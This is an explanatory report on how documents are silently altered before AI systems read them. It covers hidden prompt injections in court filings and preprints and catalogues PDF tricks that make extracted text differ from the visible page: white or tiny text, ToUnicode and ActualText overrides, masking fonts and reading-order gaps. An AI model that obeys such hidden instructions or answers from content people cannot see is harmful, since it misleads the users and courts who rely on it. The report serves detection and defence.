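# Silent corruption of documents on their way into AI systems, and how to detect it

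## How a document becomes the text a model reads

When someone gives a document to an AI system such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, other programs open the file and convert it to text or page images before it reaches the language model, the component that composes the answer. These programs form the *ingestion path*, and the text or images the model receives are the *ingested content*. Any program on the path can change the content without producing an error or a notice. Such a *silent alteration* can make the model's answer wrong even when its reasoning is correct, because the content it received differs from the document.

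This section uses an invented example, a one-page agreement under which a workshop buys valves from a supplier. The main clause reads "Payment is due in 30 days unless the goods are rejected." A footnote to "rejected" adds that a rejection must reach the supplier in writing within five days of delivery. Below the clause, a small table lists the price as $12 a valve for orders of 1–99 and $9 for orders of 100 or more. The workshop's office manager gives the page to an AI system and asks how long the workshop has to reject a bad delivery. The answer, five days, appears only in the footnote.

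### The file and its transfer

A file is a sequence of bytes, which a program interprets to produce the page on the screen. A Word file is a compressed archive that stores the main text and footnotes in separate parts, while a PDF contains instructions for drawing characters at chosen positions. Both formats can contain content that a viewer does not display. The *authored content* is everything the author put in the file. The *human view* is what a person sees when they open the file in an ordinary viewer with default settings. If the supplier's lawyer left an old 60-day clause in the file as hidden text, the clause is part of the authored content but not the human view, so a buyer who opens the file in Word will not notice it.

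The file then travels as an upload, an attachment or a download. A dropped connection can cut it short, or an intermediary can substitute another version. Sometimes the user never handles the file. OpenAI's *File inputs* explains that the company's programming interface (API) accepts a web address in place of a file. The content the web server sends to OpenAI may differ from what the same address shows in a browser.

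Two standard tools can check this stage. A *hash* is a short fingerprint of exact data. According to *FIPS 180-4*, a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), any change to the data will almost certainly change the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct two different files that share one. A *digital signature*, according to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, assures the recipient that the claimed signer signed the data and that nobody has modified it since. So if the supplier signs the agreement, the workshop can confirm that the right file arrived. But the signature does not cover the new data that the next program on the path makes from that file.

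### Text extraction and page images

There are two ways to turn a file into something a model can use. An *extractor* reads the file's internal structure and outputs text. *Rendering* draws each page as an image, much as a document viewer would, and then a character-recognition program or a model with vision reads the image.

Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, breaks extraction from Office files into three decisions: which parts to read, whether to apply display rules to stored values, and in what order to write out content that the page arranges in two dimensions. The choice of parts determines whether the footnote is extracted. When Li tested ten widely used extractors, python-docx, a common library for reading Word files, dropped footnotes by default. A system built on it would lose the five-day limit, and every remaining sentence would still be correct. Display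 rules matter if the prices are in a spreadsheet, where a cell can store one number and show another. Order matters for the table, which becomes "1–99 $12 100 or more $9" if it is written out row by row. Written out column by column, it becomes "1–99 100 or more $12 $9", and the model has to infer which price belongs to which quantity, even though every word is present.

A page image avoids these particular problems. The footnote is at the bottom, the table is still a table, and the lawyer's hidden clause does not appear. (The risk moves elsewhere: whatever reads the image can misread a character, and a $9 that turns into a $4 looks just as plausible.)

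Extraction is still the more common method, mainly because it costs less. Li estimates that it costs roughly a hundredth as much as rendering a document and reading it with a vision model, and the gap grows with length because every extra page is another image. Extraction is also faster. In Li's tests, the popular extractor markitdown took 63 milliseconds per document on average, while a procedure that rendered each document in two programs and had a model read the images took about 12 seconds. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, timed rendering plus ordinary character recognition at over 20 seconds per academic PDF. Extracted text is also easier to work with, since a program can search it, split it into passages and index it.

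Some large providers now give the model both the text and an image of each PDF page. Anthropic's API converts each page into an image and supplies the extracted text with it, according to Anthropic's *PDF support*. The text alone typically takes up 1,500 to 3,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a page. OpenAI's API also sends both for PDFs, but sends only the text of Word and slide files. Gemini processes PDFs visually and receives other documents as plain text, without charts or formatting, according to Google's *Document understanding*. Saving a document as a PDF before uploading it can therefore change what the model receives, even though the page looks the same on the screen.

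A model given both the extracted text and the page image may base its answer on either one. In March 2026, Liu and Ming tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's APIs with 25 kinds of PDF whose extracted text differed from the visible page. For more than half of the 25 kinds, each company's model returned content that did not appear on the page. Assuming the two APIs already supplied page images then, the images did not prevent these errors.

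The route can also vary within a single product. In the Claude app, the model gets text and visual elements from PDFs of up to 100 pages, but only text from PDFs of 101 to 1,000 pages, according to Anthropic's *What kinds of documents can I upload to Claude?*. Above 1,000 pages, the upload fails with an error message. ChatGPT can analyse the images in a PDF attached to a chat, but the embedded images may be missing if the user saves the same PDF as a project file, according to OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT*.

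Those rules are on public help pages, but Liu and Ming found that Gemini's web chat handled long PDFs differently without telling the user. They padded their test PDFs with harmless filler so that the test page came last. At 1, 40 and 80 pages, none of the 25 constructions affected the answer, which fits a system that reads page images. At 120 pages, 21 of them did. Liu and Ming think the cost of rendering long documents is a likely reason for the change.

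### Clean-up

Raw extracted text is untidy, and many systems filter it before doing anything else. Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *Traceable by Design*, describe a careful example, which they built to sort 4,322 submissions to a European Commission consultation by topic. For the PDF submissions, their filters strip out image placeholders, page numbers, footnotes and footnote markers. Lines that recur on more than 60% of a document's pages go too, as presumed headers and footers. (A rule like that needs an exception for one-page documents, where every line is on 100% of the pages.) Pages with fewer than 30 words left are also dropped from the text. Each surviving paragraph then gets a score:

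score = 0.55ℓ + 0.45α − 0.35δ

Here ℓ measures length, α is the share of letters, and δ is a penalty for digits, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Paragraphs that score below 0.50 do not normally go to the model, and a paragraph with under 35% letters automatically scores zero.

For finding topics in position papers, these are sensible rules. For the valve agreement they would be bad ones. The footnote would disappear together with the little number that shows there was a footnote, and a line reading "1–99 $12" would score zero, because it contains no letters. (The system has a fallback that keeps up to 60 paragraphs of a document, which would probably rescue the line on a single page but might not in a long contract.)

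The record-keeping here is unusual. Every stage writes its output to a separate file and overwrites nothing, and a list for each document shows which paragraphs the model did not receive. An auditor with access to those files could find the missing footnote. Bertaglia and colleagues matched 99.1% of the model's quotations to their source paragraphs, but this check could not reveal the omission because those paragraphs are themselves the product of the clean-up.

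### Splitting and search

A system can give a model a one-page agreement whole, but a company with thousands of contracts usually needs *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which the system searches the collection for passages relevant to the question and gives the model only those. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual preparation as converting all the source material into clean text, splitting it into passages that overlap slightly, and indexing the passages for search.

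Passages are short. The baseline system for regulatory documents in *From Naive RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval* (2026) uses passages of 500 to 800 tokens. OpenAI's hosted service defaults to 800 tokens, with an overlap of 400 between neighbouring passages, according to OpenAI's *Retrieval*. At OpenAI's settings, a page of 1,500 to 3,000 tokens becomes three to seven passages. The overlap keeps any sentence of up to 400 tokens whole in at least one passage, so the payment clause stays intact. But if the clause is near the top of a full page and its footnote is at the bottom, they will be in different passages, and a search for the payment terms may return one without the other.

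Some systems rewrite the text as well as splitting it. *Policy Central* (2026) describes a tool that looks for conflicts between a police department's policies. It keeps verbatim passages of about 600 tokens, but it also has a model, Claude Haiku, rewrite each document once as a list of one-sentence requirements. Part of the tool works from that list, so it misses any requirement the model failed to extract. Because the tool stores and reuses the list, every later scan has the same gap. Each sentence links to its source passage, so a reader can check the listed requirements but can't use the links to find missing ones. In the valve agreement, such a rewrite would be most likely to lose the exception, leaving the incorrect requirement "The buyer must pay within 30 days."

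When someone asks a question, the system ranks the passages, often by combining keyword matches with a comparison of embedding vectors (lists of numbers that represent each passage's meaning). OpenAI's service returns at most 10 results unless the developer asks for more, so a footnote ranked eleventh would not reach the model. The returned passages also tend to be ordered by relevance rather than by their place in the document. An optional setting rewrites the question before the search, turning "I'd like to know the height of the main office building" into "primary office building height". After a developer deletes a file, its passages can still appear in results for a short period, so the workshop could briefly get an answer from last year's agreement. The developer can inspect the returned passages, their scores and the rewritten query, but the office manager usually cannot.

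### Fitting the context window

The *context window* is all the text a model can refer to while it generates a response, including the response itself. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory. According to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, it holds a million tokens for the newest Claude models and 200,000 for some older ones.

A one-page document fits easily in a model's context window, but it has to share the window with other text. OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise* gives an unusually explicit account of how the product divides this space. It assumes a window of 128,000 tokens, small by current standards, and OpenAI warns that the details may change. The product puts the first 110,000 tokens of a long document straight into the context and sends the rest only to a search index. If a valve agreement is the last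 appendix in a 400-page bundle, the model receives it only when a search returns it. When several documents together exceed the limit, the product first divides 55,000 tokens equally among them, then divides another 55,000 in proportion to what is left of each. With 20 files, the equal share is 2,750 tokens, about one dense page.

Trimming can add text as well as remove it. OpenAI's API parses at most the first 1,000 rows of each sheet in a spreadsheet, then adds a model-written summary. In long conversations on paid plans with code execution enabled, Claude summarises earlier messages to make room for new ones. An agreement pasted in early may therefore later reach the model partly as a paraphrase, though Anthropic keeps the full history for the model to consult.

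The model receives the developer's standing instructions, the surviving text or page images, and the question. If processing damages the valve agreement, its text might be reduced to the payment clause followed by "1–99 100 or more $12 $9". A model given this text and the question about rejecting a delivery could reasonably answer that the agreement sets no deadline.

The office manager can see the original page and this answer, but normally not the text the model received. Li makes this point about current applications, as do Liu and Ming. Coding agents (systems that write and run their own commands) are a partial exception, because the commands show how the agent read the file. A developer who builds the whole path from document to model can log every stage, as Bertaglia and colleagues did. Someone who builds on a provider's API sees less, and what they learn may not apply to other ways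 of using the model, because Liu and Ming found that a model with the same name can receive different versions of one PDF through the API, a cloud reseller and the web chat.

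## What counts as a match between the authored and the ingested document

When two systems receive different text from the same PDF, at least one of them has received text that differs from what the author wrote. How much the difference matters depends on what has to stay the same. The strictest standard requires the same bytes, a looser one the same characters, and the loosest the same claims.

### Bytes, characters and claims

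Two files meet the byte standard if every bit is identical, which a hash can confirm. This is the right standard for the transfer, but it is nearly useless once an extractor has turned the file into text. It is also stricter than most readers need, because opening a document in Word and saving it again can change the bytes without changing any words. Files with identical bytes can still be read differently, as Liu and Ming's test PDFs showed.

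To compare text with text, the character standard needs a *canonical form*, one agreed way of storing a given text, because a computer can store the same visible text in several ways. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, lets a program store é as one character or as an e followed by a separate accent. The two look the same but have different hashes until a program converts both to one form. But every conversion rule removes some difference on the assumption that it is harmless, and the assumption can be wrong. NFKC, one of Unicode's standard forms, turns a superscript 2 into an ordinary 2, so if the valve price has a footnote marker, "$12²" becomes "$122".

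Under the claim standard, the two texts have to state the same facts and terms, in whatever words. This is what the office manager cares about, and it is the hardest standard to check by machine. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) checks documents edited by models in this way, using a separate comparison program for each of 52 professional fields. The one for recipes splits each version into ingredients, steps and tips, then weights them 40%, 40% and 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't affect the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot. None of the general-purpose measures the paper tested, including a GPT 5.4 model acting as judge, accounted for more than 25% of the variance in the specialised scores. A newer judge might do better, but this result is a reason not to assume that a model can reliably tell whether two texts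 mean the same thing.

### Soundness and completeness

Liu and Ming give the claim standard a formal version. Let V(D) be the set of claims a person can see in document D, and let X_e(D) be the set of claims in the text that extractor e produces from it. The match then has two parts:

- *Soundness*: X_e(D) contains no material claim that is absent from V(D) or contradicts it.
- *Completeness*: X_e(D) omits no claim in V(D) whose absence would change the outcome of the task.

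The subscript e is needed because the same file can pass with one extractor and fail with another. For the valve agreement, V(D) has four claims: payment is due in 30 days unless the workshop rejects the goods, a written rejection must arrive within five days of delivery, valves cost $12 each for orders of 1–99, and they cost $9 each for orders of 100 or more. An extractor that skips footnotes returns three of the four, so the result is sound but incomplete. If it also returns the lawyer's hidden 60-day clause, which contradicts the page, the result is unsound as well.

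The price table is harder to handle, because column-by-column extraction keeps every number but loses which price goes with which quantity. A set of claims has no order, so each claim has to include that pairing. Li handles this more directly by including the reading order in the human view whenever the layout has a clear one.

The definition of a match depends on the word "material". Liu and Ming call a claim material if its presence, absence or contradiction changes the answer to a question or the set of facts that a summary should contain. Under Li's similar test, a divergence matters when it changes the answer to the user's task, such as a reported value, rather than just the wording of a summary. The missing footnote is therefore a failure when the office manager asks about rejecting a delivery, but harmless when she asks about the price.

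That works well in an experiment, where the researchers choose the questions, but less well for a search index, which a company builds before anyone has asked a question. The only safe policy for the index is to assume that every visible claim will matter to some future question, which makes the claim standard almost as demanding as the character standard.

Liu and Ming also apply both properties to the model's answer, where the results can differ from those for the ingested content. For example, a model may receive the hidden 60-day clause and disregard it, so the ingested content is unsound but the answer is fine. Neither result depends on whether the document is true. If the supplier mistyped the price on the page, a faithful ingestion path delivers the mistyped price.

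### Whose view counts

Soundness and completeness compare the ingested content with the human view rather than with the authored content. If they used the authored content, an extractor that returned every hidden clause would get a perfect score, even though the person who approved the page had not seen those clauses. Li considers the risk greatest when one person inspects the file and another acts on the model's output.

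Li defines the human view of a document as what a particular application shows in its default view. The application must be specified because Microsoft Office and LibreOffice may display the same file differently. For a Word file, Li uses the pages as they would print. For a presentation, it is the slides as an audience would see them, and for a spreadsheet, the ordinary grid of cells. These choices decide several everyday cases, some with uncomfortable results.

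Speaker notes do not appear in a slide show, so a material claim that exists only in the notes counts as a soundness failure. This classification seems right if the workshop receives a supplier's sales slides and asks for a summary, since the notes might include a reminder to avoid the subject of late deliveries. But if the supplier's salesperson is rehearsing the talk, she wants the model to read the notes, and calling them a failure seems wrong.

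Authors attach descriptions to images so that screen-reading software can read them aloud to blind people, and sighted readers do not normally see them. Under the character standard, every description counts as added text. Under the claim standard, an accurate description of a chart is acceptable because it only states what the chart already shows. But if someone updates the chart and forgets the description, the model receives an old figure that contradicts the page. So does a blind reader, whose experience of the document the phrase "what a person sees" does not cover.

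Tracked changes can make it unclear even what the author's text is. Suppose the supplier's lawyer changes 30 days to 60 with tracking turned on. The Word file now contains both numbers, one marked as deleted and the other as inserted, and Word shows one or both depending on a review setting. An extractor might return either number, or both without the marks. If the workshop has not accepted the change, none of these outputs is quite right, because they all lose the marks showing that the supplier has proposed 60 in place of 30.

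Ingested content can be true but unsound. Suppose the supplier's quotation calculates the $12 price from a cost of $8 on a hidden Excel sheet. If the workshop's AI system reports that each valve costs the supplier $8, the statement is accurate and the supplier typed it, but the ingested content is unsound because the visible page doesn't include that cost. An auditor checking how the supplier arrived at $12 would want the hidden sheet included, so leaving it out would be a harmful omission for the auditor.

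Separate, labelled streams of text might serve all these readers, which a single stream cannot do. CNJ's *Nota Técnica N. 2635739* (2026), from the National Council of Justice, which oversees Brazil's courts, recommends a similar approach. It advises courts to separate the "visible canonical text" from suspicious or anomalous content such as tiny type, white text on white, comments and hidden layers. The model works mainly from the visible text. The system keeps the rest out of the main context but stores it, records its page and the reason for setting it aside, and lets a person review it. A month earlier, CIJMG's *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), from a policy centre of the Minas Gerais state courts, suggested looking into filters that simply remove metadata, hidden text and suspicious formatting. Such filters are easier to build, but they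 destroy the evidence of an attempted manipulation, and a crude one could also remove the image descriptions.

### Text meant only for a machine

The Brazilian advice was a response to real filings, and the clearest account of why they are a problem comes from a court in Connecticut. Koebler (2026), in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, reports that in July 2026 Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself in a lawsuit against a medical group, filed a motion with hidden instructions in white three-point type for any AI model reviewing the document to make its output agree with the filing. *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026), an alert from the law firm Harris Beach Murtha, says that Judge Walter Spader noticed odd stretches of white space while working through the case on paper. The hidden text had therefore changed what a human reader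 saw, even though he couldn't read it.

The judge ordered Elliott to explain himself and warned him about concealed text. Elliott hid more messages, including one on the morning of the hearing. At the hearing, he described the original instructions as an audit of the court's AI systems and the later messages as a joke. On August 6 the judge withdrew Elliott's permission to file electronically. The court does not use AI to review filings, so the instructions did not affect any ruling.

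*Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes the decision, in which Spader wrote that a filing's integrity rests on the premise "that what the reader sees is what the filer wrote". In this report's terms, the authored content and the human view must match, and Elliott had made them differ before any extractor opened the file. A hash check would have found nothing wrong, and an extractor that returned the white text would have copied the authored content faithfully. Only a comparison with the visible page exposes the problem. The sanction, which requires paper filings, makes that comparison unnecessary because paper has no text layer and leaves only the human view.

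Spader cited a Brazilian judgment from May 12. According to Sagin, in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, a labour court in Parauapebas fined two lawyers 10% of the amount claimed, or about R$84,250, over white text in a petition. The text was an instruction to contest the petition superficially and leave its documents unchallenged. Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, describe the target as the court's own AI system, but the wording better fits an opposing lawyer's AI assistant, since the defendant contests a petition. The defendant never responded, so the text had no reply to influence. The court held that the offence was complete once the lawyers had filed the text, whatever its effect.

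It also held that lawyers are responsible for the entire content of what they sign, which is less obvious when someone else prepares the file. On September 30 Alexandre de Moraes, a justice of Brazil's Supreme Court, fined a lawyer R$5,000 over a hidden line about refusing GPT's commands. The lawyer denied inserting it and said he had only filed a document he received ready-made from a colleague, according to Pontes (2026), in *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema*. If so, he had seen only the human view of his own petition. (In a separate case at the same court a week earlier, the lawyer admitted the tactic and attributed it to "anguish", according to Macia (2026), in *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso*.) Because the person who signs a document may not have written all of it, "authored content" here means whatever is in the source file, whoever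 typed it. Comparing the views can reveal the extra text, but not who put it there or why.

Academics had tried the same thing earlier. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported finding hidden instructions to AI reviewers, such as to give only a positive review, in 17 preprints (papers posted before peer review). One co-author defended the practice as a trap for lazy reviewers who hand their work to a model, a defence much like Elliott's audit story. That may matter for assigning blame, but the documents still don't match, because the model receives a sentence that a reader of the page doesn't see.

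These cases expose a gap in the formal definition. Soundness, read strictly, covers only claims, but "Give a positive review" is a command, which is neither true nor false. Liu and Ming deliberately left commands out and tested only harmless claims or answers. In practice, it makes sense to count a hidden command as a soundness failure too, at least when obeying it would change the result.

### Similar symptoms, different causes

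*Prompt injection* means placing an instruction in content so that a model follows it as if it came from the user or the system's operator. Elliott's motion involved both prompt injection and corrupted ingestion, but either can occur without the other. A web page that openly orders AI systems to recommend a product contains an injection even if it is ingested perfectly. The files in Li's attacks contain no instructions, only values or text that an extractor reads differently from a person, so a detector that looks for malicious instructions would miss them.

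An experiment with an algebra quiz falls somewhere in between. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes two PDFs that looked the same on the page, with five problems and an optional challenge. The second also had invisible text, including a sixth problem that asked for the solutions of t² − 11t + 24 = 0. Howard gave each version to Claude and to OpenAI's Codex in a fresh session and asked for a complete answer sheet. Neither added anything when given the ordinary quiz, but both solved the sixth problem correctly (t is 3 or 8) when given the altered one.

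Neither answer sheet complied with the rest of the invisible text, which included a question about the model's identity, a request involving a cryptographic signature and a phrase from *The Shining*. Both assistants also pointed out that the sixth problem was not on the printed page, so the alteration was not silent, and a teacher who read the note could cross out the extra answer. The test was run once per model per version, so it doesn't measure how often this happens, as Howard acknowledges. But it does show why searching for suspicious instructions is not enough. The sixth problem gives the same kind of instruction as the visible problems, "solve", and differs from them in being absent from the printed page.

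*Hallucination*, where a model generates a false statement from intact input, can look the same to the user as an error caused by corrupted input. If the office manager gets the answer "60 days", it might have come from the lawyer's hidden clause or from nowhere. To find out, she would have to look at the ingested content, which she usually cannot do. The Minas Gerais note separates the two by blame: hallucinations in a filing point to negligence by someone who failed to check, and hidden prompts point to intent. That rule may work for judges, but it doesn't cover an extractor that drops a footnote by default. In that case nobody acted in bad faith, and someone who carefully checked the answer against the extracted text would find it fully supported.

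Spader observed that Connecticut's new AI rule requires people to verify what an AI tool produces but does not cover a filer who corrupts the tool's input. Verification can still help a reader who checks the answer against the visible page. Li concedes that the attacks on Office files need not fool anyone who makes this check.

*Training-data poisoning* happens earlier, when someone plants material in the data from which a model learns. It damages the model itself, which can affect answers even about documents the model received intact. Ingestion corruption affects only the content supplied for an answer, so a clean copy and a better extractor will fix it. A corrupted search index can mislead many people for months, much as poisoning can, but the company can repair it by rebuilding the index, without retraining the model.

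### When the model damages the file

Sometimes the model itself corrupts the document after reading it correctly. Laban and colleagues measured this with DELEGATE-52, a benchmark of 310 work environments built on real documents from 52 fields. Every editing task has an inverse. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original ledger. The researchers chained ten such round trips, 20 edits in all, and scored how much of the original survived.

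On average, the 19 models lost 50% of the content. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, three of the strongest models at the time, lost about 25% on average, with final scores of 80.9, 73.1 and 71.5 out of 100. The exception was Python code, which 17 of the 19 models handled without loss. Giving four of the models tools for reading, writing and running code lowered their final scores by 6 points on average, although the researchers used a basic set-up, not an optimised agent. Newer models have since replaced the leaders and probably lose less.

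How the damage accumulated matters more here than the exact percentages. GPT 5.4 lost 5.7 points in the first round trip and only 0.6 in the last, but its average score never recovered. Recovery was unlikely because each edit took place in a fresh session, with the previous session's output as its source. If an earlier edit had changed 200 g to 800 g, the next session would start from a recipe that called for 800 g, usually with no sign that the amount had changed.

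The same thing can happen to the valve agreement. Suppose the office manager asks an AI system to rewrite it in plainer language, and the system changes the five-day limit for rejecting a delivery to fifteen days. She skims the result, saves it over the old file and uploads it a month later to a different system. This time the ingestion path works perfectly. The extractor returns every claim on the page and adds none, so X_e(D) is sound and complete with respect to V(D), and a hash taken when she saved the file still matches. The second system still gives the wrong limit, fifteen days. To find the error, someone would have to compare the file with the copy that the supplier signed.

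## PDF pages whose extracted text says something else

An AI system can also get the wrong deadline from a PDF page that shows the right one. The footnote can read "five days" in every viewer while an extractor returns "fifteen days". This can happen because a PDF stores what a character looks like separately from which character it is. Comparing the file with the supplier's copy would not reveal the mismatch, because the two could be bit-for-bit identical.

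### Drawing a character and identifying it

A PDF page consists of drawing commands. The commands that draw text contain *character codes*, numbers that select shapes, called *glyphs*, from a font. To show the price "$9", a viewer looks up the glyph for each of the two codes and paints it at the position the command gives. It follows the same steps whether or not the second glyph looks like a 9.

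PDF pages store text as codes for glyphs. The PDF Association, an industry body, calls the belief that they store it as Unicode a very common misunderstanding. The software that creates the file may have to add a record of which character each glyph stands for. Searching, copying and converting the text depend on this record because they need Unicode characters.

*9.10 Extraction of Text Content*, the clause of the PDF standard (ISO 32000) that deals with this, lists the methods a program can use, in order of priority:

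1. The font may include a *ToUnicode table*, which gives the Unicode character or characters for each code.
2. Without a table, the program can use the glyph's name. A font might name a shape "nine", and a standard list converts that name to the character 9. (Some fonts for Chinese, Japanese and Korean use numbered collections of characters instead of names.)
3. If that fails too, the standard has no further method to offer, and the program may choose a character for itself. Liu and Ming describe the last resort as treating the raw code as a Unicode number.

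This arrangement exists for good reasons. Many fonts draw the "ffi" in "office" as one joined glyph, and the ToUnicode table can map that glyph to three characters so that a search for "office" still works. An author can also attach replacement text, called *ActualText*, to part of a page, for instance to let a screen reader pronounce a word whose first letter is an ornamental drawing.

But the standard does not require any of these entries to agree with the glyphs. A viewer can paint the page correctly without consulting them, and an extractor can apply them correctly without examining the page, so the results can differ even when neither program has a bug. Liu and Ming point out that this design is older than language models, and that nobody writing the standard had to consider a reader who receives only the extracted text.

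### Four families of mismatch

Liu and Ming call each reproducible mismatch an *extraction gap*. They found 25 and sorted them into four families.

Three of the gaps are *semantic overrides*, in which a ToUnicode table or an ActualText entry supplies different characters from those on the page. If the table maps the glyph "3" to the character 6, the valve agreement still shows payment due in 30 days, but an extractor that follows the table returns 60. The entry changes every 3 in that font, which might make the error noticeable in a long contract full of dates. In the example agreement, the only 3 is in the payment term, so the rest of the text would be extracted correctly. An ActualText entry can instead replace a single phrase. In one of Liu and Ming's illustrations, the page shows "SAFE" and the replacement text is "FRAUD".

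Eleven gaps involve *hidden text*, like the white type in Matthew Elliott's court filing. Text can also be transparent, lie beyond the edge of the page or under an opaque shape, or belong to a layer that the file switches off. An extractor that reads the drawing commands without working out their visible effect may return all of it. Even a few hidden characters can matter. One of Liu and Ming's test pages shows the review code "LARK-27", but three unpainted characters follow it, so the extracted code is "LARK-27XQ9". In the valve agreement, one hidden zero after "$9" would raise the extracted price to $90. Extractors can't discard all unpainted text, because scanning software often adds an invisible text layer to a page image to make it searchable.

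Three more gaps concern reading order. The commands that draw a page can come in any order, because each has its own coordinates, and the order often reflects how a program generated the file. Liu and Ming made a two-column page that a person reads row by row as A, B, C, D, E, F. The file draws the whole left column first, so an extractor that follows the file returns A, C, E, B, D, F. The price table in the valve agreement can lose its pairing of quantities and prices in the same way. Extractors that work out the order from the coordinates may avoid the error.

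The remaining eight are *font-decoding* gaps, where information about a font is missing or unusual and the extractor has to fall back on something else. One test page shows "ABC", but the glyph names are in a different order from the shapes, and some extractors return "CAB". A check that only counted characters would miss this error. In another case, a missing entry leads some extractors to read the text two bytes at a time, which turns the four letters of "days" into two Chinese characters. Viewers still display the page normally without the entry.

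The font-decoding family is the least useful for inserting a particular false claim, since the attacker has limited control over the result, but it may be the most relevant to honest documents. Liu and Ming found that tools based on LaTeX, the typesetting system many scientists use, often embed fonts with no ToUnicode table. The omission is usually unintentional, but it forces extractors to guess the characters.

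Fourteen of the 25 gaps involve no hidden text. A filter that removes white, tiny or transparent characters won't fix a price table that is extracted in the wrong order. OpenDataLoader was the only publicly available extractor in Liu and Ming's tests that advertised protection against hidden instructions in PDFs. It removed near-zero-size text, zero-height text and text on switched-off layers, but it still returned the content from the other eight hidden-text gaps, one semantic override and two reading-order gaps.

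Whether a filter removes hidden text can also depend on how long the text is. The service for the Kimi K2.6 model largely removed hidden paragraphs from Liu and Ming's test documents, but a few hidden characters on the same line as a visible code usually got through, and these are enough to change an answer.

Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026, *CrackedPDFs*) note that converting a PDF to plain text can discard the coordinates, colours and font data that would show why a passage is suspicious, which leaves even less evidence for a filter that runs after extraction. They tested PromptGuard, a program that looks for injected instructions, on text extracted from PDFs with hidden commands, and it caught only a small share of them.

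### Earlier attacks

Markwood, Shen and colleagues (2017) exploited this mismatch in *PDF Mirage* using "masking fonts", which change the glyphs a viewer displays without changing the stored text. A program that extracts the text therefore gets something different from what a person sees on the page. The researchers tested this on three kinds of service that relied on extracted text.

One target was the software that assigns papers to reviewers at academic conferences, which matches uncommon words in a submission with those in each reviewer's papers. An author who wanted a friendly reviewer could put that reviewer's vocabulary in the extracted text while leaving the visible words unchanged. Markwood and colleagues rebuilt the system used by INFOCOM, a networking conference, and trained it on 2,094 papers by 114 committee members of a security conference. They steered test papers to a chosen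 reviewer, and also to several reviewers at once.

To evade plagiarism detection, the researchers stored gibberish under copied text, so the page looked normal but the extracted text was meaningless. If they masked all the text, Turnitin, a widely used plagiarism detector, would find no similarity to any other work. That would look suspicious, because even an original paper shares some common phrases with others. So they masked only part of the text in ten published papers, aiming for an unremarkable similarity score of 5% to 15%.

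The search engine test reversed the setup, with a well-known paper as the stored text and gibberish on the visible page. Bing, Yahoo! and DuckDuckGo indexed the stored text, so someone searching for the paper could land on a page of gibberish, or of advertising if the attacker chose. Google also indexed the files, but the attack on it failed.

Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats*, extended the same trick to language models. They used altered fonts to hide instructions to chatbots, such as a command to work a company's slogan into the answer. The slogan commands succeeded 70% of the time in PDFs and 47% in web pages. Commands that pushed a political perspective succeeded 63% of the time in PDFs and 20% in web pages. Xiong and colleagues think the extra markup in web pages probably interfered. These rates also depend on whether the model obeyed, so they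 don't directly measure how often the hidden text got through extraction.

In *TRAPDOC*, Jin, Sung and colleagues (2025) tried to catch students who submit whatever a chatbot gives them for an assignment. They inserted invisible words into the PDF so that the model would answer a different question. In their example, the visible task is to list all prime numbers, but a hidden "non-" before "prime" leads the model to list 1, 4, 6, 8 and 9. In the experiments, they used a model to write a false version of each passage and mixed pieces of it into the real one. The share of correct solutions to programming exercises fell below 10%.

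Jin and colleagues hoped the wrong answers would look plausible to a student who only glanced at them. That was harder with code, where the wrong programs looked quite different from the right ones. The hidden words might also reach students who haven't asked a chatbot anything, such as those who use a screen reader or copy the question into a dictionary.

In *The Hidden Threat in Plain Text*, Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues (2025) tested 19 ways of hiding or injecting content in Word, web and PDF files against five popular data loaders, the programs that open files for retrieval-augmented generation. The attacks succeeded in 74.4% of 357 scenarios. The team also reported high success rates on six complete systems, including Google's NotebookLM and OpenAI's Assistants. Luo, Zhang and Zhong (February 2026) found that altered fonts misled most of the systems they tested that relied on PDF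 text extraction, but systems that used character recognition on the page image resisted the attack.

### Searching the standard for gaps

Those experiments showed that particular tricks work but gave little idea of how many others there might be, so Liu and Ming started from the PDF standard. They used the Arlington PDF Model, a set of machine-readable tables that lists the objects in the format and the values each one may take. They had a language model go through the tables and propose places where two reasonably written programs might behave differently, and they treated its proposals only as guesses to test.

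Liu and Ming generated small PDFs for 532 groups of variations and ran them through several open-source PDF programs. In 154 groups, at least two programs produced different images or different text, and in 72 of those the extracted text differed. Many of the 72 had the same underlying cause, so they merged those. They then kept the 25 cases in which the page looked the same each time, the extracted text reliably differed from what the page showed, and one mechanism was clearly responsible.

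Liu and Ming count 14 of the 25 as having no direct counterpart in earlier work on PDFs and language models. (These are not the same 14 that avoid hidden text.) The ActualText overrides are new, for example, while the ToUnicode override closely resembles the older font attacks. Liu and Ming do not present the catalogue as complete, and a search that started from other parts of the format might well find more.

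They then built two sets of test documents. Corpus A, which tests extractors alone, has one minimal page for each gap, with a meaningless marker that is in no other file. If the marker or another predicted error appears in an extractor's output, that extractor has the gap.

Corpus B tests whether the error reaches a model's answer. Its pages look like ordinary documents, such as a news story about a library reopening after repairs. For some pages, the model summarises the story, and the attack succeeds if the summary repeats a claim found only in the extracted text. For others, the model answers a short question, and the attack succeeds if it gives the extracted answer instead of the visible one. Some gaps suit both tasks, so there are 36 combinations of gap and task. The planted content contains no commands, so a wrong answer does not depend on the model obeying an attacker.

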